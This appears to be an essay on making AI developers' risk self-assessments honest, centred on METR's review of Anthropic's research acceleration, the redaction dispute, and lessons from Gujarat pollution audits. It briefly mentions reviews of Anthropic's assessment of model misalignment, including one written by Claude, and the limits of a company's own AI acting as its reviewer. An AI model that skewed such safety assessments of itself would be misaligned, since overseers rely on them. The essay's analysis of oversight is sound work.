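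GovAI still favoured the rewrite on balance. It had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI argues that it is better to be honest than to keep a promise that nobody will follow. That seems right if the promise was bound to fail. But even an unreliable promise makes it more embarrassing for a company not to pause, so the old wording probably had some value.

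GovAI notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including failure to follow its own published framework. This raises L, the cost of getting caught, but it also gives developers a reason to publish frameworks that promise very little and are therefore hard to violate. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so its voluntary policy can be more ambitious than the one it gives regulators.

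Developers don't always have an incentive to seek a low rating. A company about to sell shares may be glad to tell investors that its AI is speeding up its research, and one that sells cybersecurity tools may not mind if people hear that its model is dangerously good at hacking. Evaluators therefore can't assume that all developers err in the same direction.

### What METR found at Anthropic

One way to raise q is to let outsiders examine the evidence. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, interviews with staff and test scores for unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR called the access "unprecedented". Anthropic could still decline individual requests, as Brinsa describes, and METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself.

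METR's main estimate, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed, but said they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old pace. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Brinsa, that figure had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

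METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its rough guess was that by October AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure. METR also said it might be overestimating, because progress on "messy" tasks that are hard to grade could be slower, and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

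Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why this may be consistent with a doubled pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold. That is three triplings in a year instead of one, so work on algorithms must go three times as fast.

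Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power matters as much as their labour and its supply stays the same, their labour has to speed up by 3², or nine times. Cotra raises this to around ten because good ideas get harder to find. Staff emoji polls are very loose evidence, so the match with 12 may be partly luck.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say which conclusions depended on the missing material, but readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR (2025) had judged the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report to be justified on balance. According to Brinsa, this time METR recorded the company's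 reason without endorsing it.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". SiliconANGLE had reported in August that Anthropic was less confident than before that the speed-up was below a factor of two, so the company had made some of its doubt public. But METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

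Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. On 6 November Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. Four days later the company declared that it had met the threshold. The outside review may not have prompted the declaration, since Anthropic had already written in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But the company had presumably seen METR's draft by then, so it is hard to know what it would have declared without METR.

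### The argument over the redactions

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's compliance with its own policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster".

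Anthropic has a better reason than most companies for keeping secrets, because if rapid progress is dangerous, helping competitors speed up is dangerous too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so an outsider can't tell how much of the decision to redact was about safety.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions in METR's report on Anthropic but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that the US Congress subpoena the company to see the redacted parts. A British parliamentary committee has asked Anthropic for them. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December in White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, called the redactions a "trade-off" that the company continues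 to assess, and declined to share the redacted parts.

The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but pointed out that the committee could still see it in confidence. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

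### Which remedies work?

The strongest evidence on how to get honest ratings comes from audits of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that put randomly chosen factories under a different system. This system assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. In the second year, it also paid them more for accuracy.

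Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most.

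| Remedy | V-Dem | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside raters | yes | yes, but Anthropic still decides the official rating | Gujarat: they need to be independent of the company they rate |
| Publishing each rating | yes, under anonymous codes | no, only the range of views | has let researchers look for bias; little evidence that it prevents it |
| Secret rater identities | yes | no, at least one review names its writers | mostly a matter of reasoning |
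| No payment from the rated | turns away experts with close political ties | takes no fee, but receives access and computing credits | Gujarat, and *Doing Business* as a warning |
| Audits | outsiders can reanalyse the published ratings | METR checks Anthropic, but few people can check METR | Gujarat |

Anthropic's auditors fall somewhere between Gujarat's two systems. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its reviews, which is a large improvement on Gujarat's old system. But Anthropic invited METR and controls what it sees, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

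METR has criticised the company anyway. For example, its May 2026 review of the February report found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted that conclusion only because more evidence, including its own tests, had appeared since the model's release.

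The terms of a review matter as much as who writes it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews silently, the public can't know how many critical ones the company has blocked. In November, METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the redaction mattered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment. Claude's review may catch mistakes, but a company's own product shouldn't count as an outside rater.

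V-Dem keeps its experts' identities secret, which helps protect them from governments. Secrecy would not have protected the raters at *Doing Business*, because the pressure came from their own bosses. Staff at an AI company are in a similar position, so they need a safe way to report problems. Anthropic has an anonymous reporting channel, and according to GovAI it shares unredacted risk reports with ordinary cleared staff. People inside the World Bank did report the problem with *Doing Business*, but only after China's false ranking had been public for more than two years.

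METR could easily publish each reviewer's estimate without revealing anything about how Anthropic trains its models. A list of ten anonymous numbers would show whether nine people thought the pace had doubled and one disagreed, or whether the estimates were spread evenly between 1.3 and 3.

With enough ratings, outsiders could also look for the pattern that exposed the auditors in Gujarat. If many developers report results just below their thresholds and hardly any just above, some of them are probably adjusting the tests. A single figure of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 is no evidence of this, particularly since METR calculated it rather than the developer.

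McCandlish's argument against disclosing the redacted evidence is about what competitors would learn, so it is much weaker against showing it to someone who doesn't build AI models and must keep it confidential. Byrne's committee may not be the best choice, because few members of parliament can interpret training data. The UK AI Security Institute could, and it already tests Anthropic's models. It could read the full report and publish a single page on whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions.
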